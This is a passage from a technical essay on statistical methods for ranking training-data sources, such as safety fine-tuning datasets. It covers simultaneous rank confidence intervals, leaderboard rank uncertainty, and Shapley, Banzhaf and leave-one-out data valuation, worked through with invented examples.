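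*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) credits Hall and Miller (2009) and Xie, Singh and Zhang (2009) with pointing out this failure at ties and near ties. It then measures how bad the failure can be by testing a simulation method from Zhang and colleagues (2014), which is meant to give intervals that contain all the true ranks at once with 90% confidence. When the true scores varied as much as the noise (a reliability of 0.5), the intervals were all correct in only 60% of trials with ten institutions and 1.6% with fifty.

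Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, found the same weakness in the bootstrap. Its intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time without ties and 66% of the time with them. Part of that drop comes from a strict definition of coverage, under which an interval is correct only if it includes every rank the tied group occupies. This definition does not explain the results of Al Mohamad and colleagues, because their simulated institutions had no exact ties.

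Simulated intervals are least reliable when data sources are nearly tied, and developers should expect near ties. Candidate safety datasets often come from similar prompts and writers, and a team compares them because none is obviously better.

### Intervals from pairwise differences

A safer method never simulates ranks. It works from the differences between scores, which vary smoothly, and turns them into ranks only at the end by counting:

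1. Calculate the difference between every two sources, with its standard error.
2. Put an interval around each difference, wide enough that all the intervals together contain the true differences with 95% confidence.
3. Call a pair *resolved* if its interval excludes zero, so that one source is better at that confidence level. (The term comes from Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*.)
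4. For each source, count the sources resolved as better, a, and those resolved as worse, b. With n sources, its rank interval runs from a + 1 to n − b.

In at least 95% of experiments, all the intervals in step 2 contain the true differences, so every resolved pair is in the right order. For each source, at least *a* others are then truly better and at least *b* are truly worse, so its true rank lies within its interval. This guarantee holds for all the sources at once. Near ties don't invalidate it, because a pair that is too close to call stays unresolved.

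Step 2 needs a threshold, and Al Mohamad and colleagues take it from a test that John Tukey devised in the 1950s. If all n sources were truly equal, noise would still create gaps between their measured scores. Tukey's threshold is the value that the largest of these gaps would exceed in only 5% of experiments. For six sources with equal and known noise, it is 4.03 standard errors, or 4.03 points in the invented example. Three of the fifteen pairs have larger gaps: A and F (5.5 points), B and F (4.3) and A and E (4.2).

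| Dataset | Measured rank | Resolved as better | Resolved as worse | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | none | E, F | 1–4 |
| B | 2 | none | F | 1–5 |
| C | 3 | none | none | 1–6 |
| D | 4 | none | none | 1–6 |
| E | 5 | A | none | 2–6 |
| F | 6 | A, B | none | 3–6 |

The experiment shows nothing certain about the ranks of C and D. F could rank as high as third, well above its simulated interval of 5 to 6.

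A team that tested each pair separately, using the 2.77-point threshold for a single comparison, would declare three more pairs different (B and E, C and F, and D and F), for a total of six. F would then appear worse than every dataset except E. But if all six datasets were equal, this procedure would still declare at least one difference in about 37% of experiments.

Even a threshold of 4.03 points is slightly too low, because it treats the run-to-run standard deviation of 2.0 as known, when the team estimated it from its 24 training runs. Allowing for the error in that estimate raises the threshold to 4.49 points, and A and F become the only pair that can still be told apart. A's interval becomes 1 to 5, F's becomes 2 to 6, and the other four datasets could hold any rank.

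Tukey's method is exact when all the sources are equal and conservative otherwise. In the simulations where the older method reached 60%, the intervals from Tukey's method were all correct 99.6% of the time, well above the 90% target. Al Mohamad and colleagues show how to reduce this excess coverage by assuming that no two sources are exactly equal. With ten sources, the test can then use a significance level of 15.8% and still give intervals with 95% confidence. The assumption is reasonable for most datasets, though not for two samples drawn from the same pool.

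They also define *rankability*, the share of pairs that truly differ. The share of pairs that the intervals resolve is a lower limit on rankability. In the table above, that share is 3 of 15, or 20%.

Al Mohamad and colleagues applied the method to Dutch hospitals that operate on abdominal aneurysms. They had data on 9,489 patients at 64 hospitals and analysed the 61 with enough patients. When they ranked the hospitals by deaths within 30 days, almost every interval covered the whole table, and the rankability was 0.001. To check whether the method was too weak, they ranked the same hospitals by the type of surgery the patients received. The rankability was then 0.24, or 0.36 with the less cautious threshold, and only seven hospitals could have been first. They concluded that the hospitals barely differ in mortality, which goes slightly further than the data allow. The second ranking shows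 that the method can detect large differences, but with an average of 150 patients per hospital, it could still miss small differences in mortality.

### One source or all of them

Intervals like those in the table are *simultaneous*, meaning the 95% confidence level applies to all six ranks together. For a *marginal* interval, it applies to the rank of one source only. A marginal interval can be narrower because it depends on fewer comparisons.

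Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm developed a general version of the pairwise method that produces both kinds. As described in *csranks*, it starts from the estimated scores and their covariance matrix, a table of how large each score's error is and how far the errors of every two scores move together. The method draws sets of random errors with that covariance and finds the largest difference between two errors in each set, measured in standard errors of that difference. The threshold is the value that this maximum exceeds in 5% of the sets. The maximum is taken over all pairs for a simultaneous interval, but only over pairs that include the chosen source for a marginal interval. A refinement sets aside the pairs already resolved and tests the rest against a lower threshold, which can resolve more pairs.

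The same paper applies the method to the 2018 PISA mathematics tests in 37 countries. The United Kingdom came 13th, and its marginal interval runs from 7th to 23rd. Colombia came 37th, and even its simultaneous interval contains only that rank.

For the invented example, with known noise, the number of comparisons changes the threshold as follows.

| Question | Pairs involved | Gap needed (points) |
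|---|---|---|
| Which of two datasets, chosen in advance, is better? | 1 | 2.77 |
| What is the rank of one dataset, chosen in advance? | 5 | 3.55 |
| What are the ranks of all six? | 15 | 4.03 |

With the middle threshold, F loses to C as well as to A and B, so its interval narrows to 4–6. This is a marginal interval, which is valid only for a source chosen without looking at the scores. The team can't rely on it because it chose F for coming last, and noise has usually lowered the score of the dataset that comes last. A marginal interval would suit a team that has just bought dataset D and wants to know how D compares with the datasets it already had. A team deciding which dataset to drop needs simultaneous intervals, which hold for whichever source it picks after seeing the results.

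### Leaderboards of language models

In 2026 several statisticians applied these methods to leaderboards, which rank language models by test scores or by people's votes. Neuhof and Benjamini calculated marginal intervals for 45 models on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with an interval containing only rank 1. The next seven models all had intervals within ranks 2 to 8, so the order among them meant little. The intervals matched Arena's published intervals for about half the models and were wider for the others.

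They controlled for multiple comparisons with Sture Holm's procedure. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one less than that number, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The procedure is valid however the tests depend on one another. In the invented example, with known noise, it resolves the same three pairs as Tukey's method.

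A model's rank can also depend on what people ask it. Avelar Menendez and colleagues estimated the ranks of ten models separately for different kinds of prompt on Arena. DeepSeek-R1 came first on problem-solving prompts, but its interval ran from 1 to 8. Grok-4 came ninth on these prompts, with an interval of 6 to 10, but first on prompts that asked for something very specific, with an interval that contained only rank 1. An average over all prompts would hide this difference. Safety datasets could show the same pattern if one protected best against requests for weapons and another against manipulation. Ranking the datasets separately for each kind of request would reveal this, but the intervals would be wider.

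The width of a confidence interval for a rank depends on what counts as one measurement. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) ranks 15 models on MMLU, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of each question. If every answer counts as a measurement, each model has 570,000, and nearly every model's interval contains a single rank. If each subject counts as one measurement, each model has only 57, and many intervals overlap. The average scores are the same in both analyses, but the narrow intervals apply only to this collection of questions, while the wider ones also apply to new subjects.

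A team that ranks datasets has to choose what to count as an independent unit. If it trains 24 models, four per dataset, and tests each on 1,000 prompts, it has 24,000 answers but only 24 training runs. Treating the answers as independent would produce very narrow rank intervals that apply only to those particular 24 models. To rank the datasets themselves, the team has to count each training run as one unit, which gives it four units per dataset. If it also wants the ranking to hold for other base models, it has to repeat the experiment on several of them and count each base model as one unit.

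*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* also gives a method for predicting a model's rank on an untested task. The method sorts the lower ends and the upper ends of the rank intervals from all the tested tasks, then cuts off a chosen fraction at each extreme. The remaining range is a *prediction interval*. Testing more tasks doesn't necessarily narrow it, because it describes how much the true rank varies from task to task. A data team could use categories of harm as the tasks and predict where a dataset would rank on a new category. But the guarantee is weak when there are few categories. With ten categories, each with 95% rank intervals, the highest coverage the method can guarantee is about 77%, and guaranteeing 90% requires 39 categories. The method also assumes that the new task resembles a random draw from the same population as the old ones, which is doubtful for new kinds of attack on a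 model.

### What changes for training data

Several methods work well on leaderboards, which have thousands of questions or votes per model, but fail with the handful of runs per source that a data team usually has.

The bootstrap is one of them, and with four runs per dataset it understates the standard error by about 13%, even before accounting for ties. The tests that Neuhof and Benjamini use also estimate the noise separately for every pair. With thousands of questions, this loses almost no power. With four runs per dataset, matched by seed, the widest of the fifteen gaps would have to exceed 8.6 of its own standard errors to pass Holm's first step, or about 12 points if the noise is as in the invented example. The gap between A and F is 5.5 points. Pooling the noise estimate over all six datasets lowers the threshold to 4.49 points, so pooling is nearly essential.

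Noise that is far from normal is harder to deal with. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest replacing the usual test with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is less sensitive to extreme values because it uses only the order of the differences. But with four matched runs, the smallest one-sided p-value this test can produce is 1/16, or about 6%, so it could never resolve a single pair. If occasional runs fail badly, as one of the three in the Greek study did, a team with few runs has to train more models or find out why some runs fail, because choosing another test won't fix the ranking. Neuhof and Benjamini also warn that the csranks software relies on normality and does not suit small samples.

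The shared baseline can also make a ranking look noisier than it is, even though the baseline's noise cancels in any comparison of two datasets. Suppose the team also trains the full mixture four times and correctly reports a standard error of √2, or 1.41 points, for each leave-one-out value. If it enters these standard errors into ranking software as if the six values were independent, the threshold for resolving a pair rises from 4.03 to 5.70 points. No pair is then resolved, and the whole ranking seems to be noise. The team can avoid this by also entering the covariances or, more simply, by leaving out the baseline and ranking the scores of the models trained without each dataset.

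Other correlated errors can help. The standard error of a difference between sources j and k is

√(σ²ⱼ + σ²ₖ − 2σⱼₖ),

where σ²ⱼ and σ²ₖ are the variances of the two scores' errors and σⱼₖ is their covariance. If the errors rise and fall together, the covariance is positive and the difference is more precise than either score. A team can encourage this by testing every model on the same prompts, starting from the same base model and using the same set of seeds for every dataset. If the errors of matched runs had a correlation of 0.5, the threshold in the invented example would fall from 4.03 to 2.85 points, and the number of resolved pairs would rise from three to six without any extra training.

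Matching seeds may not produce a correlation that large, because two runs with the same seed on different data may soon have little in common. The correlation therefore has to be measured, but four runs per dataset are too few to estimate every covariance separately, since six datasets have fifteen covariances and six variances. The practical compromise is to assume that all pairs of datasets share one correlation and estimate it from all the runs. If it is near zero, the team has lost nothing by matching seeds.

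### Are the intervals too wide to be useful?

A developer might reasonably complain that intervals such as 1–6 and 3–6 are useless, because the team started with a ranking and now has no clear order.

This complaint is partly about the data. Four runs with a standard deviation of 2.0 can't distinguish datasets 1.3 points apart, and a method that reported otherwise would be wrong. For the Dutch hospitals, the same procedure gave wide intervals for one measure and informative ones for another. Training more models would also make the intervals more informative. With sixteen models per dataset and the same measured scores, the threshold would fall to about 2 points, eight of the fifteen pairs would be resolved, and F's interval would narrow to 5–6, which the simulation had reported before the data supported it. Separating E from F would take many more runs. For a 90% chance of resolving a true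 gap of 1.3 points while correcting for all fifteen comparisons, the team would need about 81 runs per dataset, compared with 50 for a pair chosen in advance.

The complaint is stronger when applied to the standard of proof. Simultaneous 95% intervals guard against even one wrong order anywhere in the table, and a team choosing training data may not care whether it has confused B with C. Such a team can accept a weaker standard by lowering the confidence level, but this doesn't always help. At 90%, the threshold in the invented example is 3.66 points, and the team can still resolve only the same three pairs. Reducing the number of comparisons usually works better. A team that decides before the experiment that it only cares about one new dataset needs five comparisons instead of fifteen.

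A team can also make the test stricter by setting an indifference margin, a difference too small to matter in practice. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest resolving a pair only if the gap exceeds this margin with confidence. With a margin of 2 percentage points, models on MMLU that had seemed perfectly separated had overlapping ranks again. The margin keeps a team from treating a trivial difference as important just because it ran enough tests to be certain of it. For the six safety datasets, a margin of 1 point would raise the threshold to 5.03 points, and A would still be better than F.

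The intervals from the four-run experiment are wide but still useful. With known noise, A and B can be ruled out as the worst dataset, leaving C, D, E and F, while with estimated noise only A can be ruled out. Either way, the team can stop using compute on A and repeat the runs for the datasets that might still be last. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter had this kind of screening in mind for schools.

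## Shapley, Banzhaf and other averages over subsets of sources

A leave-one-out value comes from a single comparison between the full mixture and the mixture without one source. If the comparison is noisy, a team can repeat it, or also measure the source's effect in other mixtures and average the results. A *semivalue* is an average of this kind, and its noise depends on how much weight each mixture gets. Wang and Jia proved that the Banzhaf value, which weights all mixtures equally, tolerates the most noise. Their experiments valued individual training examples, up to 2,000 at a time. A team with six datasets gains much less, and the value no longer measures the effect of dropping a dataset from the full mixture.

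### Definitions

Take a source i and any subset S of the other n − 1 sources. The *marginal contribution* of i to S is the gain from adding it, U(S with i) − U(S). A semivalue is a weighted average of these gains,

value of i = Σ p(s) × [U(S with i) − U(S)],

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets of the other sources, s is the number of sources in S, and the weights add up to 1. The semivalues that matter most here differ only in p(s):

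- Leave-one-out has p = 1 for the subset that contains all the other sources, and 0 for the rest.
- Shapley has p(s) = s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. Every size of subset gets the same total weight, 1/n, which the subsets of that size share equally.
- Banzhaf has p(s) = 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for every subset.

Both averages come from game theory, with data sources now in the place of players. Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game. It equals a player's average marginal contribution when the players join in random order. John Banzhaf proposed his in 1964 to measure voting power in bodies whose members have unequal numbers of votes. (Lionel Penrose had found it in 1946, and James Coleman found it again in 1971.)

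The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Dummy: a source that adds the same amount c to every subset has the value c.
- Symmetry: two sources that add the same amount to every subset have the same value.
- Linearity: if the utility is a weighted sum of two scores, each value is the same weighted sum of the values for the two scores.
- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole gain from training on all the sources, U(N) − U(∅).

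Efficiency matters when people divide money, because the shares have to add up to the total. Wang and Jia give two reasons for dropping it when the players are training data. Test accuracy usually has no direct link to money, and many uses of the values depend only on their order, which stays the same if every value doubles. The rules that meet the other three conditions are the semivalues. (Some authors also require that adding a worthless source leave the other values unchanged. Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf all meet that condition too.)

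### Three sources by hand

Suppose a team has three safety datasets, X, Y and Z. X and Y teach the model much the same refusals, while Z teaches it to resist manipulation. The utility is the percentage of answers that are not harmful, measured for now without noise. The figures in this example are invented.

| Mixture | Utility |
|---|---|
| No safety data | 40 |
| X | 60 |
| Y | 58 |
| Z | 48 |
| X and Y | 61 |
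| X and Z | 66 |
| Y and Z | 63 |
| X, Y and Z | 70 |

X adds 20 points to a model trained without safety data, 3 points to one trained on Y (61 − 58), 18 points to one trained on Z (66 − 48) and 7 points to one trained on both (70 − 63). The leave-one-out value of X is its gain over Y and Z together, 7. With three sources, the Shapley weights are 1/3 for the empty subset, 1/6 for each single source and 1/3 for the pair, which gives 20/3 + 3/6 + 18/6 + 7/3 = 12.5. The Banzhaf value is the plain average of the four gains, 48/4 = 12.

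| Source | Gains (to nothing; to each other source; to both) | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20; 3 and 18; 7 | 7 | 12.5 | 12 |
| Y | 18; 1 and 15; 4 | 4 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Z | 8; 6 and 5; 9 | 9 | 7.5 | 7 |

Leave-one-out ranks Z first because X and Y can replace each other but neither can replace Z. Shapley and Banzhaf rank Z last because X and Y each add far more than Z to a mixture that lacks the other. The Shapley values add up to 30, the whole gain from 40 to 70, while the Banzhaf values add up to 28.5. The two methods still give the same ranking because, with three sources, every source's Shapley and Banzhaf values differ by the same constant. With four or more sources, the rankings can differ.

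### Why equal weights tolerate the most noise

The difference between the values of two sources i and j simplifies to

Σ [p(s) + p(s + 1)] × [U(S with i) − U(S with j)],

where S now runs over the subsets that contain neither source. The order of i and j therefore depends only on mixtures that contain exactly one of them.

Noise can always reverse the order of two sources whose values are nearly equal, so Wang and Jia consider only pairs with a clear difference. They call a pair *τ-distinguishable* if i beats j by at least τ on average at every size of S. In the invented example, X beats Y by 2 points when each is alone and by 3 points when each joins Z, so the pair is 2-distinguishable. X beats Z by 12 points when each is alone but loses by 2 points when each joins Y, so that pair is not τ-distinguishable for any positive τ.

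Under this condition, i beats j at every subset size, so every semivalue with non-negative weights ranks i above j when there is no noise. The theorem therefore compares semivalues only on pairs that they rank in the same order. It does not apply to X and Z, whose order depends on the choice of semivalue.

Wang and Jia then imagine an error in the score of each of the 2ⁿ possible mixtures, and measure the total noise as the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The *safety margin* of a semivalue is the smallest total noise that could reverse some τ-distinguishable pair. With C(n − 2, k) for the number of ways to choose k sources from n − 2, the margins are:

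- Leave-one-out: τ
- Shapley: τ × (n − 1)/√(Σ 1/C(n − 2, k)), with k running from 0 to n − 2
- Banzhaf: τ × 2^(n/2 − 1)

No semivalue has a larger margin than Banzhaf. (Wang and Jia's formulas leave out a factor of 1/√2 that is common to all three and does not affect the comparison.)

To see why, suppose an adversary wants to reverse the ranking of i and j with as little noise as possible. Under leave-one-out, their order depends on only two scores, those of the models trained without i and without j, so the adversary can put all the noise there. Under any unequal weighting, some mixtures count for more than others, and the adversary can concentrate the noise on those. With equal weights, no mixture counts for more than another, so the adversary has to spread the noise over half of all possible mixtures. The proof formalizes this argument with a short application of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

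A semivalue that gives one weight to subsets of odd size and another to subsets of even size ties with Banzhaf for the largest margin, but Wang and Jia see no natural reason to weight data that way.

### Using every run for every source

An exact Banzhaf value needs a trained model for every subset, which means 64 models for six sources and more than a million for twenty. Wang and Jia estimate it from a sample. For each run, the developer flips a fair coin for every source, trains on the sources that came up heads and records the score. The estimated value of a source is then

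(average score of the models trained with it) − (average score of the models trained without it).

Wang and Jia call this *maximum sample reuse* because every model contributes to the estimate for every source. Statisticians call the same quantity the main effect in a factorial experiment. The more obvious method draws a separate set of subsets for each source and trains two models on each subset, one with the source and one without. To estimate all n values within a given error, it needs on the order of n × log n runs, while sample reuse needs on the order of log n. Wang and Jia also proved that the Shapley value cannot be written as a difference between two averages like this one, however the subsets are drawn.

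Sampling subsets adds another error. The models trained with source X may happen to include Z more often than the models trained without it, and the estimate for X then includes part of Z's effect. With six sources, a team can avoid this by training on all 64 mixtures. With more sources, it can fit a linear regression of the score on all the sources, since the Banzhaf values are the coefficients of the linear function that best approximates U over all subsets.

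### Experiments on individual examples

Wang and Jia tested how stable the rankings were on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, after giving 10% of them wrong labels. They allowed 50,000 training sets for each semivalue and trained five small neural networks with different seeds on each set, which gave five versions of every value. The mean Spearman correlation between the five rankings was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. Under leave-one-out and Shapley, fewer than 10% of the images in the top half stayed there in all five versions, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

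The gap between 0.038 and 0.856 exaggerates the difference between Shapley and Banzhaf values. Wang and Jia estimated Shapley values by adding images one at a time in random order. With 2,000 images, 50,000 training sets are enough for only about 25 orders, so each Shapley value averages about 25 gains. Each Banzhaf value compares about 25,000 models trained with the image to about 25,000 trained without it. Wang and Jia acknowledge that the result depends on both the values and the estimators. The five versions also shared the same training sets, so 0.856 measures only how stable the ranking is when the seed changes. A new draw of subsets might give a less similar ranking.

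In a smaller test, they also calculated exact values for ten synthetic examples, with no estimator, and added independent Gaussian noise to the scores. The Banzhaf ranking was again the most stable. This test is weaker evidence about real training, but it shows that the advantage does not come from the estimator alone.

A stable ranking is useful only if it puts the right data at the bottom. In 13 datasets, Wang and Jia gave 10% of the examples wrong labels and flagged the 10% with the lowest values. Since the two groups are the same size, the reported F1 score is simply the share of flagged examples that really had wrong labels, and guessing would give 0.10. Some of the results were:

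| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.086 | 0.152 | 0.220 |
| MNIST | 0.165 | 0.135 | 0.193 |
| Vehicle | 0.123 | 0.410 | 0.450 |
| Fraud | 0.157 | 0.650 | 0.470 |
| Wind | 0.073 | 0.570 | 0.360 |
| CPU | 0.107 | 0.460 | 0.350 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.153 | 0.512 | 0.422 |

Banzhaf beat Shapley on eight datasets, tied on one and lost on four. Among all seven methods, Banzhaf came first on six datasets and Shapley on three. The four datasets where Shapley beat Banzhaf have only 200 examples each, so Shapley had about ten times as many random orders per example there as on the image datasets. Banzhaf won on the larger datasets, but about four out of five flagged examples there had correct labels. Banzhaf did better when Wang and Jia used the values to decide how often training should draw each example. It led or tied on 11 of the 13 datasets, though its lead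 was mostly a percentage point or less.

### Six datasets instead of 2,000 images

Banzhaf's theoretical advantage shrinks quickly as the number of sources falls. The safety margins for leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf are τ, 13τ and 512τ with 20 sources, but τ, 3.06τ and 4τ with six.

Even the 512 is less impressive than it looks, because the total noise also grows with the number of mixtures. If every score has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the total error is typically about 8σ for six sources and 1,024σ for twenty. The Banzhaf margin grows only as fast as this noise.

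Independent errors are also a more realistic description of training seeds than an adversary is. Suppose that a team with six sources trains every subset once. The formula for the difference between two values then gives a noise of

σ × √(2 Σ [p(s) + p(s + 1)]²),

where the sum runs over the 16 subsets of the other four sources. For leave-one-out a single subset has all the weight, so the noise is √2 × σ, or 1.41σ. For Banzhaf each of the 16 subsets has a weight of 1/16, which gives 0.35σ. For Shapley the weights are 1/5, 1/20, 1/30, 1/20 and 1/5 as s goes from 0 to 4, and the noise is 0.46σ. These are our own calculations, not Wang and Jia's. Each figure equals 1.41σ divided by the safety margin in units of τ, so the semivalue that best resists an adversary is also the least noisy when the errors are independent and equally large.

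But this comparison is unfair to leave-one-out, which uses only six of the 64 models to rank the sources. A team with compute for 64 runs could train each of those six an average of about 10.7 times, which reduces the noise to 0.43σ. Banzhaf's advantage then falls from a factor of 4 to 1.2. Leave-one-out would need 96 runs to match Banzhaf.

| Six sources | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
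| Safety margin | τ | 3.06τ | 4τ |
| Noise in a difference, each subset trained once | 1.41σ | 0.46σ | 0.35σ |
| Noise in a difference, 64 runs on the models each value needs | 0.43σ | 0.46σ | 0.35σ |

A simple count explains the factor of 1.2 and what happens to it with more sources. To order i and j, leave-one-out compares the runs without i with the runs without j, and each group is 1/n of the total. Banzhaf compares the runs that include i but not j with the runs that include j but not i, and each group is a quarter of the total whatever n is. The advantage in noise is therefore √(n/4). It is 1.2 for six sources, 2.2 for twenty and 22 for 2,000. With four sources it is exactly 1, so Banzhaf has no advantage at all. (With random subsets, this leaves out the sampling error described above.)

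Shapley values are noisier than Banzhaf values partly because of how the training runs are divided among the mixtures. With 128 runs, a team could train each mixture of one or five sources five times and most of the others once or twice. By our calculation, the Shapley noise would then be within 10% of the Banzhaf noise.

For the six safety datasets A to F, the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 points. If the team used 64 runs for leave-one-out, two datasets' values would have to differ by about 2.5 points for the team to rank them with simultaneous 95% confidence. With Banzhaf values and the same number of runs, a difference of about 2.0 points would be enough. This modest improvement assumes that small mixtures are no noisier than large ones.

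### Which mixtures the value describes

The gain in precision comes from measuring a source in mixtures that the team may never intend to train. With six sources, each value averages the source's gains over mixtures of zero to five others, in these proportions:

| Other sources present | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16.7% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 16.7% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 16.7% | 31.3% |
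| 3 | 0% | 16.7% | 31.3% |
| 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 16.7% | 3.1% |

With six sources, more than 60% of the weight in a source's Banzhaf value falls on mixtures with two or three of the other five. Only 3% falls on adding the source to all the rest, which is the comparison that matters to a team about to drop one dataset. In the example with X, Y and Z, a team using Shapley or Banzhaf values would drop Z, and the percentage of harmless answers would fall from 70 to 61. A team using leave-one-out would drop Y and lose only four points. The example has no noise, so more runs would not correct this mistake.

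Leave-one-out gives the wrong answer if the team must instead choose only one of the three datasets to keep. It ranks Z first, but Z alone gives 48, while X, which Shapley and Banzhaf rank first, gives 60 alone. An average over subsets suits a team that has not decided how many sources to keep, or that wants one ranking for several possible mixtures.

The size of the real differences also depends on which mixtures the team measures. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) models utility as a smooth function of the average features of the pooled data. In a large mixture, the effect of adding a dataset is then roughly proportional to its share of the total. Banzhaf values mostly come from mixtures about half the size of the full one, where a dataset's share is twice as large, so the gaps between them would be about twice the gaps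 between leave-one-out values. If so, a Banzhaf ranking would gain more reliability from the wider gaps than from the lower noise. But the model assumes that the datasets are independent draws from one population, and it may not hold for language models. In the invented example, the gap between X and Y is smaller under Banzhaf (2.5 points) than under leave-one-out (3 points).

The same analysis shows that the Shapley value of a fixed dataset shrinks in proportion to (log I)/I as the number of sources, I, grows. Under the more exact form of the formula, going from 10 sources to 100 makes both the value and the gaps between values about 5.5 times smaller. If the noise in each measured gain stays the same, a developer then needs about 30 times as many measurements per source to rank the sources equally well.

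Small mixtures also create a practical problem. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that a training procedure designed for the full dataset may make little sense for a tiny part of it. One public software package skips subsets of fewer than five examples by default. A team that trains a language model on one safety dataset out of six must either keep the number of training steps fixed, and so repeat the data, or train for less time. Both options are defensible, but they can give different values. Banzhaf depends less than Shapley on the smallest mixtures, and *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) found that Banzhaf rankings also changed least when the performance measure changed.

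### Weighted Banzhaf values

A team can move between Banzhaf and leave-one-out by flipping a biased coin. In a *weighted Banzhaf value*, each of the other sources joins the mixture with probability w, so the weight of a subset is

p(s) = wˢ(1 − w)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ.

The weighted Banzhaf value equals the ordinary Banzhaf value at w = 0.5, leave-one-out at w = 1, and the gain from training on the source alone at w = 0. Averaging it over all w from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. Li and Yu showed in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (2023) that sample reuse works for any w strictly between 0 and 1.

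Their main result is that the best w depends on the noise. Wang and Jia's guarantee covers any noise at all, including the most damaging. Li and Yu instead assume a specific pattern, in which each source multiplies the noise variance by one factor when it is present, b, and by another when it is absent, a. If the errors of different mixtures are independent, the most robust semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value with

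w = a/(a + b).

By "most robust" they mean that the values as a whole have the least uncertainty in the worst case, which is not quite the same as having the most stable order. Equal factors give w = 0.5, which is the ordinary Banzhaf value. If the noise falls as sources are added, the best w is above 0.5, because larger mixtures give less noisy measurements. The effect is small in realistic cases. For example, if each source cuts the noise variance by 20%, the full mixture of six has about half the standard deviation of the empty one, but the best w is only 0.56.

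Li and Yu tested the formula on two datasets of ten examples each, where they could calculate every value exactly. It predicted a w of 0.53 for both, and the values calculated with that w did give the most consistent rankings. On 20 larger datasets, they compared rankings across ten seeds. The mean correlation ranged from 0.56 to 0.97 for Banzhaf and from 0.00 to 0.33 for Shapley, although the Shapley estimates again came from far fewer gains per example. Yet w = 0.5 was best on only one of the 20 datasets. The best w was lower on 16 of them, including two where it was zero.

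Those two results are a reason for caution about choosing a value for its stability. At w = 0, each example's value comes from a model trained on that example alone. On one dataset this produced a correlation of 0.997 between seeds, but the ranking contains no information about how the examples work together. Li and Yu found that the most consistent semivalue was generally not the best at finding wrong labels.

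For six datasets, a w of 0.8 is a sensible compromise if the team expects to keep most of them. Out of 64 runs, about 34 would leave out one source, 21 would leave out two and nine would leave out more. The full mixture needs no runs because its score cancels out of every comparison. By our calculation, the noise in the difference between two sources' values is about 0.38σ, compared with 0.35σ for Banzhaf and 0.43σ for leave-one-out. The value measures what a source adds to a mixture that contains, on average, four of the other five.

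### Confidence intervals for averaged values

The standard error of a Banzhaf value has to come from σ, the variation between runs on the same mixture, so the team has to train at least some mixtures more than once. A Banzhaf value is a difference between two averages, but with few sources, calculating its standard error from the spread of scores in each group gives a badly wrong result. In the example with X, Y and Z, the scores without X are 40, 58, 48 and 63. These scores contain no noise, but they vary widely because the other sources vary. If every subset gets the same number of runs, the difference between any two values has the same noise, and the previous section's method for turning differences into rank intervals applies without change.

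A second kind of uncertainty arises when the dataset is a sample. A hospital that sells patient records, for instance, may supply 500 at a time from a much larger collection, and a different 500 would have a different value. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, treat a provider's Shapley value as a random quantity and estimate its mean and variance. They repeatedly draw a fresh sample from every provider and calculate the Shapley values. The spread across these repeats gives a standard error for each mean.

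They illustrate the procedure with three providers and two repeats. The estimated Shapley values are 2.5, 2.0 and 4.5 in the first repeat and 2.0, 3.5 and 2.5 in the second, so the second provider moves from last place to first. The change may come from the records the providers happened to supply or from error in the estimates, since each estimate averages only two random joining orders. The averages across repeats are 2.25, 2.75 and 3.5, with standard errors of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.0, so two repeats are too few to rank the providers.

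In experiments with ten providers, Jia and Pei separated the error due to sampling records from the error due to using a limited number of random orders. Increasing the number of repeats from 10 to 200 reduced the variance of the estimated means by about 94%, close to the 95% that independent repeats should give. They also tried drawing one pool of records from each provider and resampling from it, which needs far less access to the original data. The variation between resamples doesn't include the error from drawing the original pool, so an interval based on it is too narrow. A developer who measures safety datasets on one fixed subsample of each has the same problem.

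### Shapley values of whole preference datasets

Semivalues have been impractical for large language models because they require training a model on every subset of sources. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) propose a way to value whole preference datasets after training only one model per dataset, so six datasets require six training runs instead of 63.

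Their method applies to algorithms that train a model directly on preference pairs by comparing it with a reference model. Suppose the developer trains on the datasets one after another, each time using the latest model as the reference. If every stage reaches its exact optimum, and the data determine that optimum uniquely, each dataset shifts the log-probabilities of the possible responses by an amount that does not depend on what came before. The shifts then simply add up. Write π₀(y) for the base model's probability of a response y, and πᵢ(y) for its probability after training on dataset i alone. For the model trained on a set S, the log-probability of y is

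log π₀(y) + Σ [log πᵢ(y) − log π₀(y)],

summed over the datasets in S, apart from a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt. This is enough to test whether the model prefers a safe answer to a harmful one, for any of the 64 mixtures, without training it.

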